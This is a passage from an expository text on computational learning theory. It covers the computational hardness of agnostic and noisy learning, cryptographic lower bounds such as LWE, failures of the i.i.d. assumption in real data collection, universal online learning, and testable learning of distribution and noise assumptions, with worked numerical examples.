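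Computing the exact posterior is harder still. A Bayesian learner gives every rule a weight in advance, lowers the weight of rules that fit the data badly, and predicts by a weighted vote of all the rules. With conjunctions and clean labels, finding one rule that fits is quick, but an exact vote requires counting the rules that fit. For each negative example, a rule must contain at least one condition that the example violates. Counting the sets of conditions that meet all these requirements is a standard hard problem, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

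In formal work, computation usually counts as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem size. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) makes running time part of PAC learning, as Valiant did. His time limit also applies to evaluating the returned rule on a new case. Otherwise, a learner could immediately return the raw training data with an instruction to search for the best rule, leaving all the work until prediction.

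The elimination learner meets this standard. With 100 features, its single pass over 114,500 examples requires at most about 11 million feature checks, which take well under a second on a laptop. But it avoids the search only if the labels contain no errors.

### Noisy labels bring the search back

Some noise is harmless to the running time. Suppose a clerk flips each label with probability 10%, independently of the case. For any condition, let v be the share of all cases that violate it and a the share that violate it and are truly acceptable. The share that violate it and carry the label "accepted" is then

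0.9a + 0.1(v − a) = 0.1v + 0.8a

For a condition in the true rule, a is zero. If all cases are equally likely and the true rule has three conditions, the formula gives 5% for each true condition and 10% for each condition on an irrelevant feature. A learner that counts violations can tell them apart and keep the right ones. It needs more examples than it would with clean labels, but it still runs in polynomial time. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, note that efficient learners of this kind exist for conjunctions and for halfspaces, which include every conjunction. A halfspace labels a point by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. With yes/no features, it adds up weights for the features and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold.

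The correction fails if the clerk's errors depend on the case, for example if he mislabels mainly one unusual type of applicant. It also fails if the true rule is only approximately a conjunction. The learner is then in the agnostic setting and has to find the conjunction with the fewest errors.

This problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Finding an approximate answer is also NP-hard. Feldman and colleagues proved that for any constant ε > 0 it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples correctly, even when some conjunction labels a fraction 1 − ε of them correctly. With ε = 0.01, finding a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples is NP-hard even when some conjunction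 is right on 99% of them. Getting 50% is trivial, because either "always yes" or "always no" is right on at least half of the examples.

Their proof starts from an NP-hard labelling problem, which asks for a label on every node of a network such that connected nodes have compatible labels. They turn it into a learning problem with one feature for each pair of a node and a possible label. A solution to the labelling problem then corresponds to a simple rule that fits almost all the examples. The positive and negative examples come from two distributions with the same first four moments, so a halfspace that spreads its weight over many features can barely distinguish them. A halfspace that does better than chance must therefore concentrate its weight on a few features, which can be used to find a partial solution to the labelling problem. Finding even a partial solution is NP-hard, so finding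 such a halfspace is NP-hard too.

The same contrast holds for halfspaces. *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2010) points out that linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits the data perfectly if one exists, but that the problem becomes NP-hard when the best halfspace fits only a 1 − ε fraction of the data. Realizability can therefore make the computation feasible as well as reduce the number of examples needed.

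### Finding a rule and making predictions

A proper learner returns a rule from the class under study, while an improper learner may return any rule that a computer can evaluate quickly. A theorem about learners that return a halfspace does not cover learners that return other kinds of rules.

Checklists of the form "yes if at least k of these items are present" are halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) cites a result of Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn such checklists properly, meaning that its output must also be a checklist. But an efficient algorithm can learn a halfspace with unrestricted weights that predicts as accurately as required. A hospital that wants only predictions can use that halfspace, but one that wants a checklist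 its nurses can apply by hand still faces the hard problem.

For conjunctions with arbitrary label errors, improper learners are faster than exhaustive search, though nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time. For years, the fastest known method took about 2^√n time for n features, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren reduced the exponent to about the cube root of n in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025). Their algorithm learns disjunctions, which accept a case if at least one listed feature is present, but swapping "yes" and "no" turns these into conjunctions.

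Their algorithm treats cases with few features present separately from cases with many. When few are present, a polynomial of fairly low degree closely approximates any disjunction, and linear programming can fit that polynomial. If the best disjunction accepts nearly all the cases with many features, the algorithm can accept them all. Otherwise, it guesses one that the best disjunction rejects. If the guess is right, none of the features present in that case belong to that disjunction, so the algorithm discards them and continues with a smaller problem. It needs few guesses before the problem becomes trivial, but all of them have to be right, so it repeats the whole procedure many times.

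With 100 features and an excess risk of 0.1, the formula in their outline gives about 10^14 if every hidden constant is 1, compared with about 10^20 for the older method. These figures are only a rough guide, because the constants are in the exponent. They apply to both the running time and the number of examples. The agnostic bound from the previous section requires only about 23,000 examples, and the extra ones are needed to make the computation faster.

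*Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm, even an improper one, can learn conjunctions agnostically if refuting random K-SAT formulas is as hard as researchers suspect. A K-SAT formula is a list of constraints on yes/no variables, each involving K of the variables. When the constraints are random and numerous, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, and refuting one means certifying that no assignment satisfies it.

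The history of that assumption is a reason to read hardness claims as carefully as zero-risk claims. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, derived similar results from a broader and more speculative assumption about random constraint problems. About a year later other researchers refuted that broader assumption, as *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) recounts. The refutation removed the reason for believing that the learning problems concerned had no fast learners, though it didn't provide a fast learner for any of them. The narrower assumption about K-SAT later restored part of that reason.

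### Trading examples for time

The sample bound and running time in a claim can both be correct but belong to different algorithms. Blanc and colleagues constructed a class for which no single algorithm can achieve both, under standard assumptions about computation.

The construction starts from satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes/no values to n variables satisfies a logical formula. Each formula φ defines one rule in the class, and each case consists of a formula and a position i. The rule for φ outputs "no" on every case with a different formula. On a case with φ itself, the output depends on whether φ is satisfiable. If it is, the rule outputs bit i of an encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order. If it isn't, the rule outputs "no". The encoding uses an error-correcting code whose length is a constant multiple of n, and a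 decoder can recover the assignment even if a small fixed fraction of the encoded bits are wrong.

The class has VC dimension 1 because it cannot label any two cases in all four ways. If the two cases contain different formulas, no rule accepts both. If they contain the same formula, a rule gives them either two "no" answers or the two bits fixed by the encoded assignment.

One learner needs only 460 examples, however large n is, to have at least a 99% chance of an error below 1%. Every accepted example contains the formula φ, so after seeing one, the learner can try all 2^n assignments, find the first that satisfies φ and write down the exact rule. If accepted cases make up at least 1% of the distribution, the learner has a 99% chance of seeing one. If they make up less than 1%, always answering "no" has an error below 1%. But with 100 variables, the learner may have to try about 10^30 assignments.

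Another learner needs more examples but almost no computation. It memorizes the accepted examples and labels everything else "no". This is the overfitting rule from the papaya example, and it works here because each rule accepts at most a constant times n cases. A sample of order n/ε covers enough of them for the learner to reach risk ε without solving the formula.

In between, Blanc and colleagues show that a fast learner with few examples could be turned into a fast algorithm for SAT:

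1. Take a formula φ and draw m random positions in its encoded assignment, where m is the number of examples the learner needs.
2. The correct labels for these positions are unknown, so try all 2^m combinations.
3. For each combination, run the learner and read off its predictions for every position.
4. Decode the predictions into an assignment and check whether it satisfies φ.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the combinations is correct. The learner then probably returns a rule with few errors, the decoder removes them, and the check succeeds. If φ is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the check. The total time is about 2^m times the learner's running time, so if SAT is slow to solve, either m or the learner's running time has to be large.

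The size depends on the assumption. The weaker assumption in the table is NP ≠ RP, which implies that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm with one-sided error solves SAT. The stronger one is the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which implies that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve SAT. Both lower limits apply to learners that must reach a certain small constant error rate.

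| Examples | Running time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/ε, for any n | Exponential in n is enough | Proved outright |
| Order log n | Not polynomial | NP ≠ RP |
| δn, for a small constant δ | More than 2^(δn) | Randomized exponential time hypothesis |
| Order n/ε | Order n/ε is enough | Proved outright |

The δ in the table is unrelated to the failure probability. Under the stronger assumption, increasing the sample by a constant factor cuts the running time from exponential to linear. NP ≠ RP alone does not settle what happens between log n and n examples.

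Nobody needs to learn this class in practice, but it matters because its VC dimension of 1 is the lowest a non-trivial class can have, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the tiny sample size that results. The lower bounds also hold for improper learners, so letting the learner output a rule from outside the class does not help. Blanc and colleagues use the construction to prove an equivalence. If NP = RP, an efficient algorithm can learn every class whose rules a computer with an NP oracle could list efficiently, using a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. If NP ≠ RP, there is such a class that no efficient algorithm can learn from a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension.

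### Hardness borrowed from cryptography

The class built from SAT becomes easy to learn with enough data. So far, proving that a class stays hard to learn with any amount of data has required assumptions from cryptography or about random problems. Blanc and colleagues describe formal obstacles to deriving such results from NP-hardness.

Cryptography is a natural source of hard learning problems because encryption fails if an attacker can learn to predict it. Many recent proofs use a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE). It starts with a whole number q, say 17, and a secret list of d numbers from 0 to 16. Each example consists of d random numbers and a label. Each random number is multiplied by the matching secret number, the products and a small random error are added together, and the label is the remainder after dividing the total by 17. If d is 2 and the secret is (3, 5), the example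 (4, 9) gives 12 + 45 = 57, which leaves a remainder of 6, and an error of 1 makes the label 7. The task is to distinguish such data from data whose labels are purely random.

Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover the secret from about d examples. With them, each step of the algebra combines the errors of several equations, and for large d the accumulated error soon hides the secret. Cryptographers have found no efficient way around this. If none exists, no efficient learner can predict LWE labels noticeably better than chance, whatever kind of rule it returns, because such a learner could be used to distinguish LWE labels from purely random ones. One could train it on half of the data and test it on the other half, where no predictor could beat chance if the labels were random.

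Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, apply this to a case that looks easy. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the labels are arbitrary, and the learner competes with the best halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. Let opt be the error rate of that halfspace. Assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most

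opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c)

for any constant c > 0. They start from a version of LWE with Gaussian inputs and convert each label into a yes or a no. Purely random labels become coin tosses. Labels made with the secret leave a halfspace in the secret direction that is right noticeably more often than half the time, so a learner with a small enough excess risk would reveal which kind of data it had received.

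The tolerance in this theorem shrinks very slowly. For a million features, 1/√(ln d) is still about 0.27. The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no limit for a particular d, but it shows how little the Gaussian assumption helps when labels are arbitrary. For a fixed tolerance, polynomial-time algorithms exist, but the running time of the known ones is a power of d whose exponent rises steeply as the tolerance falls. Other algorithms guarantee an error rate of at most a constant times opt, which is useful when opt is close to zero but nearly useless when it is 20%.

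The same paper covers fairness audits, where the auditor looks for the subgroup that a decision rule treats most differently from the overall population. If each subgroup consists of the cases on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, then under the same assumption no polynomial-time audit can guarantee finding a subgroup whose disparity is even 1/d^k of the largest, for any fixed k. A large disparity may therefore exist even when an efficient audit finds none.

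Learning can be computationally hard even when the labels are not arbitrary. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) studies Gaussian inputs whose labels come exactly from a small neural network, so that network has zero risk. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (a ReLU unit). The learner may return any function with a small mean squared error. Chen and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner for all such networks with two hidden layers would give an unexpectedly fast algorithm for Learning With Rounding, a variant of LWE in which rounding replaces the random errors.

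The construction of the hard networks starts with a yes/no function that is already hard to learn and applies it to the signs of the Gaussian inputs. A ReLU network is continuous and can't reproduce the sign's jump from minus to plus exactly, so the construction adds units that push the output towards zero when an input is too close to the jump.

A second result in the paper needs no cryptographic assumption but covers fewer algorithms. It applies to statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages that may be slightly wrong. Examples are the learner that corrected for the clerk's random errors and noisy gradient descent, an idealized version of the usual training method. Chen and colleagues show that any such algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers.

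*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn if the labels contain a little Gaussian noise, with a variance that may be as small as one over any fixed power of d. Weak learning, which only requires beating the constant prediction by a margin of one over some power of d, is already hard. The networks in the proof imitate a rapidly oscillating wave along a secret direction, and the number of hidden units has to grow slightly faster than √d. An efficient learner would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The best known polynomial-time approximation for that problem dates from 1982 and has an error factor exponential in d. The theorem leaves open the case of exponentially small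 noise, where methods too fragile for real data might succeed.

### Why trained networks succeed anyway

Engineers routinely train networks far larger than these, and the networks often predict well. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a single efficient algorithm that works for every network in a class. The networks on which such an algorithm fails have a cryptographic secret built in, and data about images or loan applications presumably contain no such secret. The size of the hidden network also matters. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm for ReLU networks of any depth, without constant terms, that runs in time polynomial in the number of inputs if the network's size and the target error stay fixed.

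Lower bounds for one family of algorithms can also overstate how many samples an efficient algorithm needs. In an example from *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), the task is to recover a hidden signal in p dimensions from noisy four-way arrays of numbers. For symmetric arrays, statistical-query algorithms need about p³ samples, but an efficient spectral method outside that family succeeds with about p². For p = 100, ignoring constants, that is a million samples compared with ten thousand.

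Still, this reply depends heavily on the word "presumably", because no theorem identifies the real problems on which gradient descent succeeds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the empirical success of deep learning as beyond what any single classical framework explains, and gives the example of lazy training, a regime in which the network is so wide that its internal features barely change. A theorem about this regime may explain why training converges, but it may not explain how ordinary networks learn useful features. A developer who cites such a theorem for an ordinary network is applying it to a different algorithm from the one in the proof.

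A method that works in practice can recover part of a guarantee, and how much depends on the setting. In the realizable setting, it can recover the full guarantee for the model it returns, because the finite-class theorem covers every rule in the class that fits the whole sample, however it was found. If a heuristic with no theory behind it returns a conjunction over 100 features that fits all 114,500 clean examples, its risk is at most 0.001, with the usual 99% confidence over the draw of the sample. Checking the fit takes a fraction of a second. The same holds for a trained network with zero training error, provided that the class was fixed in advance and the bound for a class of that size isn't vacuous.

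In the agnostic setting, a heuristic recovers only half of the guarantee. With 57.6 million examples, the error rate of every conjunction over 100 features is within 0.001 of its training error, with 99% confidence. If a heuristic returns one with a training error of 8%, its risk is therefore at most 8.1%. But the theorem's other bound, an excess risk of at most 0.002, is guaranteed only if the heuristic has found the lowest training error. The best conjunction might have an error rate of 7.9% or 1%, and nobody can tell which from the heuristic's output. To recover this bound, somebody would have to prove a lower limit on the training error of every conjunction, which is again a hard problem in general.

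An approximate posterior is even harder to check. It can miss a large group of well-fitting rules and still look stable, because nothing in its output shows that they are missing.

All these checks apply to one trained model. When a company retrains on new data, the heuristic may fail to find a rule that fits.

### Questions about the computation

- Which step of the proof searches or adds up over the whole class, and does the stated running time include it or only count calls to an oracle?
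- How does the running time grow with the number of features, the size of the true rule and 1/ε, and what does it come to for the problem at hand?
- Do the sample size and the running time belong to the same algorithm? If not, how many examples does the fast algorithm need?
- Does the fast algorithm rely on clean labels, or on errors that are independent of the case?
- If someone cites a hardness result, does it concern rules of a particular form or all predictors, and which unproved assumption does it need?
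- If engineers run a substitute for the algorithm in the proof, what can they verify about its output: that it fits every example, how far it is from the best rule, or neither?

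## Whether the data come from the process the proof describes

Even with enough examples and a learner that finishes, the proof's guarantee doesn't apply if the training data break its assumptions. The finite-class theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that their labels are correct, and that the class contains a perfect rule. Theorems about noisy labels replace the last two assumptions with a model of the noise. Many fast learners also need inputs from a particular kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian.

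### How data collection breaks the assumptions

The proof multiplies m probabilities to get (1 − ε)^m, which is valid only if the examples are independent. They are not independent when the same subject appears repeatedly. Suppose a hospital has 26,578 records with 20 yes/no features, all from 1,000 patients whose answers hardly change between visits. A rule that is right about a patient's first record is then right about nearly all of that patient's other records, so the sample is equivalent to about 1,000 independent examples, and the bound on the risk rises from 0.1% to about 2.7%. Splitting the records at random into training and test data hides the problem, because the same patients appear in both sets.

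Drift does less damage, as long as the draws stay independent and the true rule stays the same. If a rule has error rate ε_i under the distribution at draw i, the probability that it fits the whole sample is

(1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) … (1 − ε_m) ≤ e^(−(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_m))

This is the old bound with ε replaced by the average of the ε_i. So the theorem still limits the average risk over the collection period, but not the risk at the end of it. If the final month supplied a fiftieth of the data, an average risk of 0.1% allows an error rate of up to 5% in that month. If the true rule itself changes, there may be no rule that fits both the early and the late examples.

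Selective labelling is harder to notice. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose the rule for who would repay has three conditions, none of them about feature 7, but the bank's old policy was to lend only to people with a "yes" in feature 7. Every past borrower therefore has a "yes" in feature 7, so the elimination learner never drops the condition "feature 7 is yes", however many loans it is trained on. The learned rule may make no errors on past borrowers. If all combinations of feature values are equally likely among applicants, it wrongly rejects one applicant in 16, which is half of those who would repay. The draws can be i.i.d., but P is the distribution of past borrowers, not of applicants.

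A deployed model can have the same effect on its own later training data. Suppose the bank trains the elimination learner on a small sample, and the surplus condition "feature 7 is yes" survives. The bank then lends only to applicants the model accepts and retrains every month on the results. Only a good applicant with a "no" in feature 7 could remove the condition, and the model rejects them all. The error is therefore permanent, even though the model makes no mistakes on each month's data. The bank can correct this by lending to a random 1% of the applicants its model rejects. Each new applicant then has a 1 in 1,600 chance of supplying the missing evidence, so about 7,400 applicants give a 99% chance of correcting the error.

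Feedback can also change the labels. For example, a hospital alarm predicts that a patient will deteriorate, the staff treat the patient, and the record shows that the patient did not deteriorate. The next model learns to classify such patients as safe. The proof's labelling function no longer exists, because the label depends on which model was running at the time.

Omitting a single feature from the data can break realizability. If the true rule depends on a 21st feature that nobody recorded, two cases with the same values for the 20 recorded features can have different labels, and no rule over those 20 features can label both correctly. The proof for the realizable setting then no longer applies, because it assumes a true rule that fits every sample.

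Real data are almost never exactly Gaussian. Ages, for example, are recorded in whole years, and incomes have a long upper tail. The shape of the input distribution matters mostly in the agnostic setting, where fast learners for halfspaces rely on a polynomial that is close to the halfspace on average. Extreme inputs spoil this approximation because polynomials grow quickly. Clumps of inputs near the boundary also spoil it, because the halfspace jumps from "no" to "yes" there.

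### One per cent of wrong labels

Suppose the 26,578 data points in the running example are i.i.d. and the true rule is a conjunction, but a clerk flips each label with probability 1%. Then about 266 labels are wrong, and the chance that none is wrong is about 10^−116.

If the clerk wrongly rejects an acceptable case, the elimination learner ignores it and loses one useful example, which does almost no harm. But a wrongly accepted case makes the learner delete every true condition that the case violates. When all cases are equally likely and the true rule has three conditions, one wrongly accepted case that violates one of them leaves only two true conditions in the learned rule. Once the surplus conditions are gone, this rule accepts a quarter of all cases, while the true rule accepts an eighth. One wrong label in 26,578 has therefore produced an error rate of 12.5%, compared with the theorem's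 bound of 0.1%.

The true rule rejects seven-eighths of all cases, so about 233 of the 266 wrong labels are the harmful kind. These almost certainly make the learner delete all three true conditions. It is left with an empty rule that accepts everything and has an error rate of 87.5%.

More data make this problem worse. With clean labels, 126 examples were enough for exactly zero error with probability above 99%. With the clerk's errors, the chance that 126 examples contain no harmful label flip is about one in three, and it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

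One pass over the data can detect this failure. The elimination learner's rule is the strictest conjunction that accepts every example marked "accepted". If it also accepts an example marked "rejected", so does every other conjunction that fits the accepted examples, which means no conjunction fits the sample. In that case, either some label is wrong or the true rule is not a conjunction, but the check doesn't show which.

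The violation-counting learner from the discussion of noise and running time handles the clerk easily. Among the examples marked "accepted", each true condition has about 133 violations and each condition on an irrelevant feature has about 1,760. But the counts are this far apart only if both answers to each irrelevant feature are common among acceptable cases. If acceptable cases almost never had a "no" in feature 7, the unnecessary condition requiring a "yes" there would have as few violations as a true one.

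### How far the i.i.d. assumption can be weakened

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked how little one can assume about the order in which cases arrive. The cases can come from any random process, with any dependence or drift, and a fixed unknown function labels them without noise. A learner is universally consistent for a process if, for every such function, its long-run average loss tends to zero as the training sample grows.

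On some processes, no learner can succeed. If the cases are customer numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with arbitrary labels, no number recurs and past labels don't help predict the next one, so every learner can only guess. Hanneke therefore looked for a learner that succeeds on every process where at least one learner of its kind can.

He found such a learner for the self-adaptive setting, in which the learner keeps updating its rule from the unlabelled cases it encounters. He also proved that none exists for the inductive setting, where the rule stays fixed after training. Learning is possible for exactly the same processes in both settings, but in the inductive setting, choosing a learner that works requires knowledge of the process. A developer who freezes a model after training therefore has to assume more about the data than one whose system keeps adapting.

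More processes are learnable in the online setting, where the learner sees the true label after every prediction. Blanchard (2022) found the exact condition in *Universal Online Learning*. For every way of dividing the possible cases into countably many regions, the number of different regions the process visits in its first T steps must grow more slowly than T. Every i.i.d. process satisfies this condition, but the customer numbers do not, because they visit T regions in T steps.

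Blanchard also found a single rule that succeeds online whenever success is possible, solving a problem for which Hanneke had offered $5,000. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar past case, is universally consistent for i.i.d. data, but Blanchard constructed a learnable process on which it fails. In that process, a few bad past cases are repeatedly used as nearest neighbours and cause an error each time. His rule limits the errors any one case can cause by deleting it once it has been used twice as a nearest neighbour.

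These results allow any labelling function. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, extended them to yes/no rules from a given class. For some classes, every process is learnable online. Cut-off rules on the number line are one such class, but no single learner for them works for every process. A single learner works for every process exactly when the opponent in the guessing game of Bousquet and colleagues must eventually run out of cases, as happens in every finite class.

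In the running example, the online guarantee is that the elimination learner makes at most 21 mistakes on any sequence of cases, provided it sees the correct label after every prediction. Its first mistake deletes 20 of the 40 conditions, one for each feature, and every later mistake deletes at least one more. The argument uses no probability, so repeated patients and drift don't affect the bound. But someone must keep supplying correct labels for the bound to hold. If the learner stops updating after its training sample, it may make any number of mistakes on later cases.

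Hanneke and Wang also cover the agnostic case, where the labels may be arbitrary and may even depend on the learner's earlier predictions. For the same classes and processes as before, the gap between the learner's average loss and that of the best labelling the class allows shrinks to zero in the long run. This result covers the hospital alarm, where the model alters the labels, but not the bank, which never sees labels for the people it rejects.

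Apart from the count of 21 mistakes, these are consistency results and give no sample size. Hanneke also argues that no consistent statistical test can determine whether a process is learnable, so learnability has to be assumed.

### Learners that may refuse

The shape of the inputs is easier to check, because a learner needs to test only the properties that its proof uses. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing each agnostic learner with such a test, an approach now called testable learning. The combined procedure receives i.i.d. examples and either refuses or returns a rule. It must meet two conditions:

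- Soundness: whatever the distribution, the probability that it returns a rule with excess risk above ε over the class is at most δ.
- Completeness: if the assumption holds, it returns a rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness rules out a learner that always refuses. Soundness allows the learner to accept data that break the assumption, as long as the rule it returns is still good.

In the agnostic setting, held-out error cannot show whether the data meet the proof's assumptions. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan consider a learner that promises excess risk of at most 0.01 and returns a rule that is wrong on 25% of fresh cases. The class may contain an almost perfect rule that the learner missed because the inputs were not Gaussian. Or the inputs may have been Gaussian, with every rule in the class wrong at least 24% of the time. The learner should refuse in the first situation and accept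 in the second, but the held-out error is the same in both. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) calls this difficulty of verifying success a major and often overlooked issue with agnostic learning.

Testing the whole distribution is not feasible either. No finite sample can establish that data are close to Gaussian in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Testing whether all combinations of n yes/no features are equally likely takes on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² examples, where ε is the total variation distance from uniform that the test must detect. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^17 examples.

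Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's test for halfspaces instead compares moments, which are averages of products of features. Under a standard Gaussian distribution, the average of x₁² is 1, that of x₁⁴ is 3, that of x₁²x₂² is 1, and any product with an odd power averages zero. The test has four steps:

1. For each feature, estimate how often its absolute value exceeds a cut-off t, and refuse if this happens too often.
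2. Draw fresh examples and discard those in which any feature exceeds t, since a few huge values could ruin the averages.
3. For every product of features up to a total degree Δ, compare the average over the remaining examples with the Gaussian value, and refuse if any of them differs by more than a tiny tolerance.
4. Otherwise accept.

A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability shows why the test needs to check high-degree moments. Its first three moments are 0, 1 and 0, the same as a standard Gaussian's, but its fourth moment is 1 instead of 3.

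The proof that the test is sound has two parts. First, if the moments match, then in every direction the inputs are not too spread out, and any interval of width ε contains at most a constant times ε of the probability. Second, these two properties let a polynomial of moderate degree approximate every halfspace on average. The learner fits such a polynomial to the labels, so its excess risk is small even if the inputs are not Gaussian in other respects.

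For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but this test would take too long to run at a useful accuracy. The highest degree is (1/ε⁴) · ln⁴(1/ε), which is about 281,000 for ε = 0.1. The 2022 moment-matching work reduced the exponent of the running time from about 1/ε⁴ to about 1/ε². The best known learners without a test have the same exponent, so in this case testing the assumption adds little to the order of the running time. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, the running time is still about 20^100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

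For yes/no features, the corresponding assumption is that all cases are equally likely. The test checks only small groups of features, and whether every combination of answers within each group is about equally common. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to check. The groups again get larger as ε falls.

Some classes have no fast test. For convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, a known agnostic learner takes about n^√n steps for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every learner with a sound and complete test needs a number of steps exponential in n. Their argument replaces the Gaussian distribution with a list of M points drawn from it. A test that sees far fewer than M examples can't distinguish the list from the Gaussian, so it must accept. But the list contains many points none of which lies in the convex hull of the others, so a convex set can include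 any subset of them and exclude the rest. The labels the learner has seen therefore don't help it predict the others. Matching moments fails here even though it would have seemed just as promising, since low-degree polynomials also approximate convex sets well under a true Gaussian distribution.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, studied a more general way to weaken the test. They fix a class of yes/no rules and test only whether some rule in it accepts noticeably more or fewer cases than it would under the reference distribution. For a class of VC dimension d, a sample of order d/ε² is enough. For conjunctions over 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, instead of 10^17.

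Such a test misses any difference that does not change the share of cases each chosen rule accepts. Suppose the inputs in the running example are uniform over the cases with an even number of yeses. Half of all possible cases never occur, but every conjunction with fewer than 20 conditions still accepts exactly the share it should. Bun and colleagues prove that any testable learner for a class can serve as such a test. Conversely, such a test can be used to build a testable learner if the learner can also query the labels of cases it chooses. They also study how to compare two unknown distributions, which an analyst could use to look for drift between early and late records.

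The original definition also allows a learner to refuse because of a trivial deviation, and real data always deviate a little. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) gives faster learners for a tolerant version, in which the learner must accept whenever the inputs are close to the assumed distribution. The method needs two polynomials for each rule, one never below it and one never above it, with a small average gap between them. If the data's moments match those of the assumed distribution, both polynomials have the right averages, and the rule's average lies between them. For rules that combine k halfspaces in any way, the paper reduces the degree needed at a fixed accuracy from exponential in k to about k⁵. The degree is roughly the exponent of the running time, so this is a large gain in theory but does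 not make the learners practical.

### Testing the noise

Noise models differ in how tightly they restrict label errors. Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability. Massart noise lets the probability vary between examples but caps it at η. Adversarial noise, the agnostic setting, places no restriction on the errors.

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient test of whether data fit an assumed noise model. It covers Gaussian inputs and halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. If the noise rate η is a fixed amount below 1/2, the learner runs in polynomial time. When it accepts the data, it certifies that its output is nearly as accurate as the best such halfspace.

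To see what it has to check, take a candidate halfspace h and a rival f. They differ only on the cases where they disagree, so

error of f − error of h = P(they disagree) − 2 · P(they disagree and h is wrong)

Under Massart noise, the true halfspace is wrong on at most a share η of any region, so the difference is at least (1 − 2η) · P(they disagree), which is never negative. The certificate must show something close to this for every rival at once, without assuming the noise model. Checking the rivals one by one would take time exponential in the number of features. Goel and colleagues instead divide the space into thin strips parallel to the boundary of h and check low-degree moments within each strip. One test certifies that the share of cases on which h and any rival disagree is close to what the angle between them implies. A related test limits how many of h's errors can lie in the region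 of disagreement, even though the noise may depend on the features.

*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to boundaries through the origin. Its learner checks that each strip contains the right share of the inputs and has the right moments, and that the labels agree with h often enough when weighted by the square of any low-degree polynomial. The running time is d^(polylog(1/ε)) for d features, which is slightly more than polynomial. It also grows steeply as the noise ceiling η approaches 1/2, because the exponent contains a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 for η = 10% and 25 for η = 40%. The paper gives evidence that efficient testable learners cannot avoid this dependence on η, although learners without a test can.

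Goel and colleagues prove that when the ceiling is exactly 1/2, testing takes more than polynomial time if Learning With Errors is hard. At this ceiling, every label may be a fair coin toss. Learning is then trivial because all rules are equally good, but a testable learner has to accept such data, and to do so it must certify that no halfspace beats 50%. If Learning With Errors is hard, fast algorithms cannot do this because they cannot distinguish coin tosses from labels that some halfspace predicts better than chance.

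All of these guarantees for new cases require i.i.d. examples. Goel and colleagues note that when their learner accepts, its halfspace is close to optimal on the data set even if the examples are arbitrary. But this does not guarantee that the halfspace will be close to optimal for new patients if the data set is 1,000 people recorded 27 times each, because recordings of the same person are not independent.

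### What the data cannot settle

*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) examines what one can learn from i.i.d. data about the lowest risk in a class when nothing else is known about P. A held-out test of one good rule is enough to show that this risk is low, but no such test can confirm that it is exactly zero.

Showing that the lowest risk is above zero is much harder, because the claim concerns every rule in the class. For a small class, the training data can be enough to show it, because if no rule fits the whole sample, no rule is perfect. This is how one pass over the data exposed the clerk's errors. But a large neural network may fit any labels it receives, including wrong ones, in which case a perfect fit is not evidence about whether the lowest risk is zero.

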